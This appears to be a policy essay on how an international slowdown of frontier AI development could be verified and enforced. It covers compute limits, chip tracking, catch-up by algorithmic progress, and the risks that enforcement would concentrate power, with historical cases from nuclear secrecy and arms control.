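*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects that shortcut. It argues that the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips, not their share of the total, because enough old chips could still train a dangerous model after newer ones had far surpassed them. It also predicts that voluntary registration would fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

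### Finding data centres and checking their work

A frontier data centre is hard to hide. Elon Musk's AI company opened one in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and developers have since planned sites drawing a gigawatt or more, about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. Such a site needs its own substation, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Independent researchers already track the largest projects using satellite images and building permits.

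Small clusters are much less visible. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most the treaty draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site, draw only about 20 kilowatts. Satellite images and power records can help enforce a limit on giant training runs, but officials would need sales records, informants or searches to enforce the draft's much lower limit.

Governments and companies already use some of the methods that a slowdown would need:

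| Method | What it could show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and customs records | Who bought chips and where sellers sent them | In use, though smugglers evade them |
| Satellite images, permits and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Resident inspectors | What equipment a site has and what its staff are doing | Common in nuclear power and banking; a few AI companies admit outside evaluators voluntarily |
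| International chip register | Who owns each chip | Proposed |
| Remote location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Early versions exist |
| Inspection of computer logs | How a data centre has used its chips | Companies keep logs, but no treaty lets foreign inspectors see them |
| Cryptographic proof from the chip | Whether a particular kind of work took place | In development |
| Limits built into chips | Nothing, but they would stop a chip from exceeding a set amount of work | Proposed |

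Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a register that would track chips from the factory to each later owner. Sellers would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The proposal also includes chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures are not ready, especially those that require new hardware.

A location check works by timing a reply. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software for such checks. The treaty draft expresses doubt that remote checks can replace visits yet. According to the draft, owners could probably circumvent the checks if inspectors did not already know where the chips were.

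Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what the chips are doing, which is hard unless the machines are off. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests putting inspectors on site, where they could examine equipment and question employees. It argues that combining simple methods like these would make a large unapproved training run very hard to hide.

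But inspectors who can read everything may also learn military and commercial secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a possible solution, in which chips use cryptography to prove how they were used without revealing the details of training. If it worked, a government could show that it had kept to a limit without giving its rival a copy of its best model.

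Specialists disagree somewhat about how close this kind of verification is to being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could check many agreements without speculative new technology. It estimates that they could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from both countries, is more cautious, saying that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and still need research and testing.

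In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A slowdown that began before the tools were ready would have to rely more on people, though Amodo recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers in any case.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on her years in enforcement against money laundering. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and that governments should instead try to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice. Whether this would be enough depends on how much damage undetected cheating could cause.

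### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how many chips a register could miss. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That is a small part of the trade, since by late 2025 Nvidia was selling more than that to data centres every week.

At the treaty draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would still buy 96,000 of them. The draft limits a training run to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 16 chips would take about two years to reach. All 96,000 would reach it in about three hours if somebody could connect them and use them efficiently.

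This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers and some of the money paid for other equipment. But it supports the draft's point about absolute numbers. Smuggling a few percent of CFCs did little harm, but one or two percent of the world's AI chips could be enough for a forbidden training run.

Smuggling would probably be harder under an agreement that included China, because Chinese officials would also be looking for the chips. The current trade exists partly because the Chinese government has no reason to stop it.

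### How long a limit on compute lasts

The main objection to relying on chips is that algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number a developer needs. Suppose that training a model with some banned capability now takes an amount of compute C, and that a hidden project can gather only a smaller amount, H. If methods improve so that the same capability takes g times less compute each year, then after t years it takes C divided by g<sup>t</sup>. The hidden project succeeds when that has fallen to H, which happens after

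t = ln(C/H) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a project with a hundredth of the compute it needs, C/H is 100. If g is 3, t is 4.61 divided by 1.10, or about 4.2 years. If g is 10, t is 2 years.

If inspectors seized nine-tenths of the hidden chips, the project would take only 2.1 years longer at g = 3, or one year longer at g = 10, rather than ten times as long. The formula also assumes that the hidden project's hardware never improves. If its computing power doubled every two and a half years, the 4.2 years would shrink to about 3.3.

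Joe Carlsmith makes the same kind of calculation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. If the leading developer paused, a rogue project with 10 percent of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. However, Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the project with 1 percent could take anywhere from under three years to nearly eight.

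Other estimates differ even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts improvement in algorithms at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, by a forecaster named Eli, finds that most measurements fall between 2.5× and 3.5× but gives 6.3× as a best guess. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the true rate could be 10× or more, and that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

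The table shows how many years a hidden project would need at each rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Source | With 10% of the compute | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | Amodei's 2025 guess | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 6.3 | Eli | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's high case | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The figure of 60 is probably too high here. It is based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, after others had reached it, and it rests partly on subjective weights. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version thinks 60 is too high but 3 is too low. Developers who are catching up can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers. During a halt they could still copy existing models this way, but nobody would be releasing stronger ones. Rates between 3 and 10 times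 a year seem more plausible, and at those rates a project with 1 percent of the compute would need two to four years to catch up.

The falling price of using a model is a separate trend, though people often confuse the two. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is what a customer pays to have a model do a task, so it also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. *The Price of Progress* found prices falling five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after removing the effects of competition and hardware. It would therefore be a mistake to put Roodman's 13 into the formula, which would give a project with 1 percent of the compute just 1.8 years. Falling prices matter because they let more people afford to use a dangerous model that already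 exists.

### Why hidden projects might be slower or faster

Small projects may not benefit from everything the big companies have learned. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements are valuable only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that past progress would have looked much less impressive if developers had not been using more compute each year. A hidden project with only a few hundred chips might therefore improve much more slowly than the usual estimates imply.

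Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better model designs made training 3.7 times as efficient over the period, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly under twofold a year. At that rate, a project with 1 percent of the compute it needs today would have enough in about seven years.

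This evidence is encouraging but limited. The largest of these training runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the treaty draft would allow, the tests were fairly easy, and the experiment left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

Epoch AI also suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, so a ban on algorithm research might miss most of it. To stop the progress that comes from data, a government would have to restrict people who collect, write and clean text, including many who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

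AI-accelerated research could make g larger than any past average. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a review for METR, examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Since February 2026, this error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Better methods probably explain some of the acceleration, but newer models may also have had more compute, so the figures don't show that g is seven times as large.

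Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models that can do long technical tasks can help invent better training methods. If they doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the 4.2 years in the example would fall to 2.1.

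Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research too if it reduces both the number of people working on AI capabilities and the compute available for their experiments. But companies would still have their existing models and could use them for research unless inspectors also monitored what those models were doing.

Limits that count only raw operations could become outdated here too. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips were better at running agents than their speed alone would suggest, so officials who counted only operations would have missed more than half of the growth in agent capacity.

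### Models that people have already downloaded

Chip monitoring can prevent someone from training a new model, but it does little about an old one that thousands of people have copied. Bogaart and colleagues describe tests that Epoch AI ran on isolated computers with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. Governments could not recall GLM 5.3 by signing an agreement now, just as the American government could not recall copies of the encryption program PGP.

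A hidden project can also start from a downloaded model. Improving that model usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so C in the formula becomes smaller. This is partly why the treaty draft allows less compute for further training than for new models.

The treaty draft calls for a halt to begin before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would also have to control its use, and if people had downloaded it, inspectors would have to control its use on every computer that could run it.

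### How reach grows with the length of a pause

The formula can also show how much hidden compute a pause could tolerate. Suppose a banned model now takes 100,000 H100s a few months to train. The table gives the number of H100s that could train the same model in the same time by the end of the pause. Inspectors would have to keep every hidden project below that number.

| Length of pause | If g = 3 | If g = 10 |
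|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 years | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 years | 3,700 | 100 |
| 5 years | 410 | 1 |
| 10 years | 2 | Less than one |

For a pause of one or two years, inspectors could miss a thousand chips or more and still enforce the pause. They would look for data centres, and the rules would mainly affect chipmakers, cloud computing companies and a few dozen AI developers. That is narrower than chemical weapons inspections, which cover thousands of plants.

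By the fifth year, the answer depends heavily on g. With a threefold yearly gain, inspectors would have to look for machine rooms with a few hundred chips, which many universities and medium-sized companies own. With a tenfold gain, a single chip would be enough. After ten years, even the slower rate would make one or two chips dangerous, and inspectors would have to start paying attention to the owners of powerful home computers. Barnett's prediction looks much more plausible by then.

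The exact numbers depend on the assumption that hidden projects learn the latest methods and can use them on a small scale. A stricter initial limit would also give a government more time before it had to tighten the rules. But any fixed limit eventually fails if research continues, and governments that want to prolong the pause have three main ways to respond.

Regulators can tighten the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise them regularly, using tests that show when a model has reached a known level of ability with less compute than before. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the European Union's AI law without a full vote of parliament. Quick revisions would be useful, but they would also let officials extend the rules to thousands of new people without a legislature's approval. The limit in the treaty draft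 already starts at 16 chips. If progress is threefold a year, the figure its drafters use, keeping the same level of protection would mean cutting the limit to about five chips after a year and to one chip after two and a half years.

Governments can also slow the research, as the treaty draft would, to guard against sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits useless with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

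The AI Futures Project prefers a milder way to slow research, which is to cap companies' research compute. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof also recommends a cap, calling it less harmful than blocking data centres or pausing training runs. AI researchers test most of their ideas on large numbers of chips, so a cap could reduce g while inspectors continued to watch only the companies. It would not affect someone who found a better method with few or no chips.

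The third response is to watch more people. The treaty draft restricts research partly to avoid ever having to monitor home computers. It expresses the hope that the research ban will have negligible effects outside AI. That seems optimistic, given how much of the progress may come from data.

Carlsmith is more worried about restricting research. He thinks a government could enforce restrictions fairly well within its own borders, since governments already forbid some biological and chemical research and a serious law deters most people. He thinks enforcement between rival countries would be far harder. The United States might be able to confirm that China was not building new data centres, but it could hardly rule out a secret team of researchers. He writes that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no such team existed would be "extremely scary in itself", even with AI tools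 that protected people's privacy.

He also sees a problem with ending a pause safely. Before a country could resume development, an international body might have to study its new model and the methods behind it. If rival governments had staff on that body, the methods would probably leak, and hidden projects could use them to catch up sooner.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer, if it kept tightening its limits. He doubts it could do so for decades, but adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research. His view fits the numbers better than either the claim that chip controls are useless or the hope that they could unobtrusively support a fifty-year halt.

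The treaty draft proposes a longer halt with more enforcement, arguing that one hidden project could kill everyone, but it also acknowledges that the halt may not last. If the aim is only to gain two or three years, a few undiscovered projects with old chips are a tolerable risk.

Governments could extend a halt without searching homes if they dismantled the large stocks of AI chips and the factories that make them. The treaty draft estimates that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Dismantling the large stocks would end that access for more than a billion users and would still leave the chips in gaming computers.

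## Whether enforcing an AI slowdown would concentrate power

Even if inspectors only visited data centres, the people who sent them could become very powerful, because they would decide who may use chips that hospitals, newspapers, armies and political parties increasingly depend on. Nick Bostrom worried that a tightly policed prohibition could drift towards global totalitarianism. But even without surveillance of the public, a slowdown could give too much power to a chip regulator, a single international AI project or the companies that help write the rules.

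### Control of the chips

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips to uranium, but the chips have far more uses. Governments watch enriched uranium closely without needing to watch the people who use electricity from a reactor. The same AI chips, however, can train a forbidden model, translate novels or analyse a political party's voter lists. Inspectors who want to rule out forbidden training may therefore learn a lot about legitimate work, and an official who can switch the chips off can stop all of that work.

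How much leverage chip controls give the enforcer depends on the method. Officials can use a register to see who owns the chips, but it doesn't let them interfere. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, which would let whoever issues the licences shut them off. A government could use that power against a foreign country in a trade dispute, or against a broadcaster it dislikes at home.

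The United States already uses export controls on chips as leverage over China. A worldwide system of chip controls would extend that leverage to nearly every country and leave them no rival supplier. The system could also be hard to end. The officials running it would probably have a say in whether AI was still too dangerous, and they would lose much of their power if they decided it wasn't. That conflict of interest would be especially worrying in a country whose leaders were already weakening its courts and elections.

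These dangers mostly come with long halts. A law that made a few companies wait 90 days before using a new model for research wouldn't give anyone control over someone else's computers.

### A single project

Carlsmith is not very worried that regulation within one country would concentrate power. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft but does not build aircraft, and manufacturers can show it their designs without showing each other. An AI regulator could work the same way, so the power to stop a model would stay separate from the power to use it.

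Carlsmith thinks this separation would be much harder to keep between rival countries, because no neutral body exists that both would trust with their secrets. They might respond by pooling their methods in one international project, which would then have the world's best AI and no competitor. Or one country might become so dominant militarily, perhaps with the help of AI, that it could impose a halt on the rest. He is particularly worried about military dominance, even by a democracy.

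Whether a halt needs such a dominant enforcer depends partly on what each government wants. In Carlsmith's example, a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if its country builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10 percent. Suppose the government values a future its country dominates at 1, extinction at 0, and a future in which neither country dominates at *s*. If the rival is holding back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*s*, so the government should hold back as long as *s* is more than about 0.56.

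Two governments like this each mainly need reassurance that the other is also holding back, which inspectors can provide. Force becomes necessary if one government doesn't believe in the danger, or cares so much about winning that it would accept a 50% chance of extinction. Carlsmith recognises that real governments may be like that.

He also warns that if democracies slow down and lose their lead, power could shift to authoritarian countries. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. A slowdown that bound China equally would reduce the problem, although it might still give Chinese companies time to catch up.

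### Rules written by the leading companies

In September 2026, a few American companies called for a coordinated slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded that he fears those companies will end up in charge. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but uses the word "cartel" for a group of dominant companies that sets both the safety standards and the pace.

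His best historical example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three firms that rated bonds, but never published criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three such firms 25 years later. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. In 2006 Congress set out a clearer way for competitors to qualify, but the same three firms still issue the great majority of ratings.

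The example is a good warning about any law that lets licensed organisations test AI models. A government could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria from the start and not letting developers choose and pay their own examiners. The example is weaker support for Gomez's argument about the slowdown itself, and he has a commercial interest in that argument because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

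*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar worry among critics that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. But a rule that delayed only the most capable models should help smaller companies catch up. Such a rule would protect the leaders if compliance were too expensive for other companies.

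A complete halt to large training runs would protect the owners of today's best models more. Under MIRI's draft treaty, they could sell those models for decades without facing a new competitor. Governments would probably have to regulate their prices or make them share the models.

At the 2026 G7 summit, the companies also offered governments a part in setting standards, under a common framework in which governments would share some oversight with them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. These conditions would address most of Gomez's complaint.

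### Secrecy orders and the hydrogen bomb article

Limits on research come closest to restricting speech. The draft treaty would ban publishing or teaching some ways of making AI more capable. The United States has restricted technical knowledge in this way before, mostly to protect military secrets.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid inventors to disclose the contents of a patent application if it thinks disclosure would harm national security. Inventors may claim compensation, but anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and lifted 40.

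Most orders concern inventions the government has some stake in, but some silence private inventors working on their own. There were 53 of these "John Doe" orders in 2007 and none in 2024. By 2007 nobody had successfully challenged one in court, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The law on nuclear secrets goes further, because it applies without an official order. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that this "born secret" rule may already apply to AI models that can produce information about nuclear weapons. The government has rarely used the rule against private research. The Federation of American Scientists first reported that there had been only one case, involving a method of enriching uranium with lasers, and then learned of at least one other.

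The best-known test of the law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish it. The government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to stop publication, and he ruled in its favour. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reported that Warren thought wrongly blocking the article would seriously harm press freedom, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

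The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It ended because a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, which left the government with little to protect. *The Progressive* published the article that November, and no higher court decided whether Warren was right. Although the law stopped a magazine with a known address, it could not stop other people from working out the same information.

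American courts nearly always reject prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a law classifying AI research would lead to such restraints. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Officials in 1979 could point to bombs that had already exploded, but Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI. The AI agents that attacked other companies' computers in 2026 give the government better evidence that AI is dangerous, but it would still have to show that a particular paper was dangerous.

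They think courts would more readily accept a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. The rule would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They also doubt that the Constitution protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, though it probably does protect algorithms. American law therefore permits limits on models much more readily than limits on ideas.

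Secrecy can work without a law. In 1940 a group of physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding their results because they feared a German atomic bomb. Mark and Scher give the example of an unpublished finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a ban on publishing would affect universities most.

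A vague ban could also silence people it was never meant to cover. Under the first atomic energy law, researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to publish. AI research overlaps with statistics, linguistics and neuroscience, so a cautious university might tell its staff to avoid any work the ban might cover.

### Whether building AI needs a security state

All of this assumes that people would be freer without a slowdown. In *Der Atomstaat* (The Nuclear State), published in 1977, the journalist Robert Jungk argued that building a dangerous technology can also threaten freedom. He reasoned that a country that relied on plutonium would always have to protect it from thieves and terrorists. He expected the authorities to vet workers, spy on opponents of nuclear power and treat protest as a security threat.

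That same year, Germans learned that their domestic intelligence service had broken into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the nuclear industry, and planted a microphone. The service wrongly suspected him of links to terrorists, and he lost his job.

But Germany did not become the state that Jungk described. It kept its guards and background checks mostly at the plants, and Germans protested against nuclear power, sued over it and eventually voted it out. Germany also abandoned the kind of reactor that would have used the most plutonium, so it never fully tested his prediction. France did separate plutonium on a large scale and remained a democracy.

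The political theorist Langdon Winner helps explain what Jungk got wrong. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he separates technologies that require a certain kind of authority from those that merely fit well with it. He also asks whether that authority has to extend beyond the technology to the rest of society. The atomic bomb is his clearest example of a technology that requires such authority, because no country could safely keep one without a strict chain of command. But a country can have that chain of command for its bombs and still hold free elections.

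Frontier AI may come to be developed with more of the secrecy and security that surrounded the atomic bomb. The more dangerous a model is, the more its owner has to worry about theft, and a government that believed it was racing for superintelligence would probably want soldiers guarding the data centres and security checks on the staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from most of its workers and nearly all of Congress.

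AI could also make a police state much cheaper to run. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI models can transcribe and summarise phone calls without employees or informants. Rulers have also needed people willing to use force. In October 1989 East German security forces let a huge demonstration in Leipzig go ahead, and the regime fell soon afterwards. Machines that followed orders would remove this check on rulers.

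*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, admits that governments could abuse its powers to centralise computers, monitor training runs and track researchers. Its main reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that the present course is more dangerous, because control of a superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people at a private company.

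That comparison depends on someone being able to control a superintelligence, and the draft also argues that developers are not on track to learn how to control one in time. If nobody could control it, the danger would be extinction rather than dictatorship. The reply is strongest for people who think control is likely, but they have less reason to want a long halt.

The draft also leaves existing AI in use, and that AI is already good enough for a great deal of surveillance. A halt would prevent more powerful tools but would not stop a government from using the ones it has. Preventing that would take separate laws on surveillance, which countries need with or without a slowdown.

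A better argument for acting early is that waiting could make enforcement harsher. *Would concentration of power be bad*, an essay about the spread of dangerous AI, argues that the more AI spreads at first, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. A limited slowdown now could help governments avoid the mass surveillance that Bostrom described if they used the time to build defences, but otherwise it would only delay the problem.

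### Safeguards and their record

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, giving rules an expiry date and requiring transparency. The MIRI draft adds narrow authority and control by several countries. Governments have tried all of these safeguards, and some have worked much better than others.

Enforcement powers have stayed narrow most reliably where the law named a physical thing. International inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium for more than half a century without gaining power over other industries. Laws with vague purposes are easier to extend. In 1978 American officials used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on a university researcher's encryption device and a voice scrambler for CB radios, then lifted both orders after the inventors went to the press.

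A limit on the number of chips is usefully precise, but officials would have to keep lowering it. Making a legislature approve each reduction might leave a gap for hidden projects, but it would stop officials from extending a data-centre rule to home computers without a vote.

**Expiry dates** can fail to end government controls. US secrecy orders on inventions last only a year in peacetime, but the Federation of American Scientists (2017) found that most are renewed every year. In 2024 the government lifted about one in 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year. The agency that asked for an order also decides whether it is still needed, and hardly anyone outside the agency can judge whether that decision is right. The law suspends even this yearly check during a national emergency, and the one President Truman declared in 1950 did not legally end until 1978.

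Expiry dates have worked better when a measure lapsed automatically unless a public vote extended it. In May 2000 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, for twelve months. The ban lapsed on schedule after they made peace. The much harsher sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so a single veto could keep them in place. An AI halt with a fixed term would be easier to end if it went wrong, but a single government could also end it too early by blocking its renewal.

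**Judicial review** has restrained several government-imposed halts. German judges made the state compensate nuclear companies, and the US Supreme Court overturned Carol Anne Bond's conviction under the chemical weapons law. Secret courts have a worse record. From 2006, an American court that met in private and heard only the government's side repeatedly approved the mass collection of phone records. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled it illegal.

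Courts may be less useful when a judge fears a catastrophe. Warren ruled for the government in 1979 partly because a mistaken ruling against it seemed so much worse than a mistaken ruling in its favor, and lawyers could make the same argument in almost any AI case. Judges would need independent experts to tell them whether the danger was real.

**Published inspections** let outsiders see whether enforcers are doing their job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its reactor inspection reports, so local residents and journalists can read about a plant's faults. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the criteria for secrecy orders on inventions were unpublished, so the public could not know how far the orders extended.

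American AI policy has already had a similar problem. On 1 August 2026, the White House said it had finished a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. A month later, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to find out what the system contained, which companies had joined and what legal authority it had (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Inspectors would have to keep some details secret, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon. But a government wouldn't help anyone make a weapon by publishing its rules, the names of the companies it inspects and the number of times it has blocked a model.

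**Shared control among states** makes it harder for one government to use the system against the others. The fund that pays poorer countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals is run by a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries, so donors cannot dictate terms on their own. This probably helped keep nearly every country in the Montreal Protocol.

The council in the MIRI draft would have two members, the United States and China. Each could stop the other from abusing the system, but nothing would stop them from agreeing to abuse it together, and other countries would have no vote. The draft limits membership so that the council can act quickly. A compromise would let the two governments order urgent inspections but require a wider vote to impose sanctions, lower the limits or extend the halt.

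**Public consent** to a slowdown already partly exists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

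The same people had little confidence in those who would run a slowdown. Only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle it well. People who want AI to slow down may still object to inspectors, higher prices or limits on research. Prohibition had enough support to enter the Constitution, but voters turned against it after living with its enforcement.

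Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. Such an assembly brings together randomly chosen people who resemble the wider population, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017 to consider its near-total ban on abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for years. The assembly recommended a much more liberal law, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution.

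In France, by contrast, the government and parliament weakened or dropped many proposals from a 150-member climate assembly, although President Macron had promised to pass on the assembly's proposals "without filter". An assembly's influence depends on what politicians have committed to do with its advice, and Ireland's assembly was followed by a referendum.

An assembly on AI could not judge on its own whether a chip limit was technically sound, so it would depend heavily on expert advisers, many of whom would have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them. One country's assembly also would not bind another country. But its members could say how much surveillance they would accept for a given increase in safety. They could also meet every year to advise on whether a halt should continue, and unlike the officials running the halt, they would not lose their jobs if it ended.
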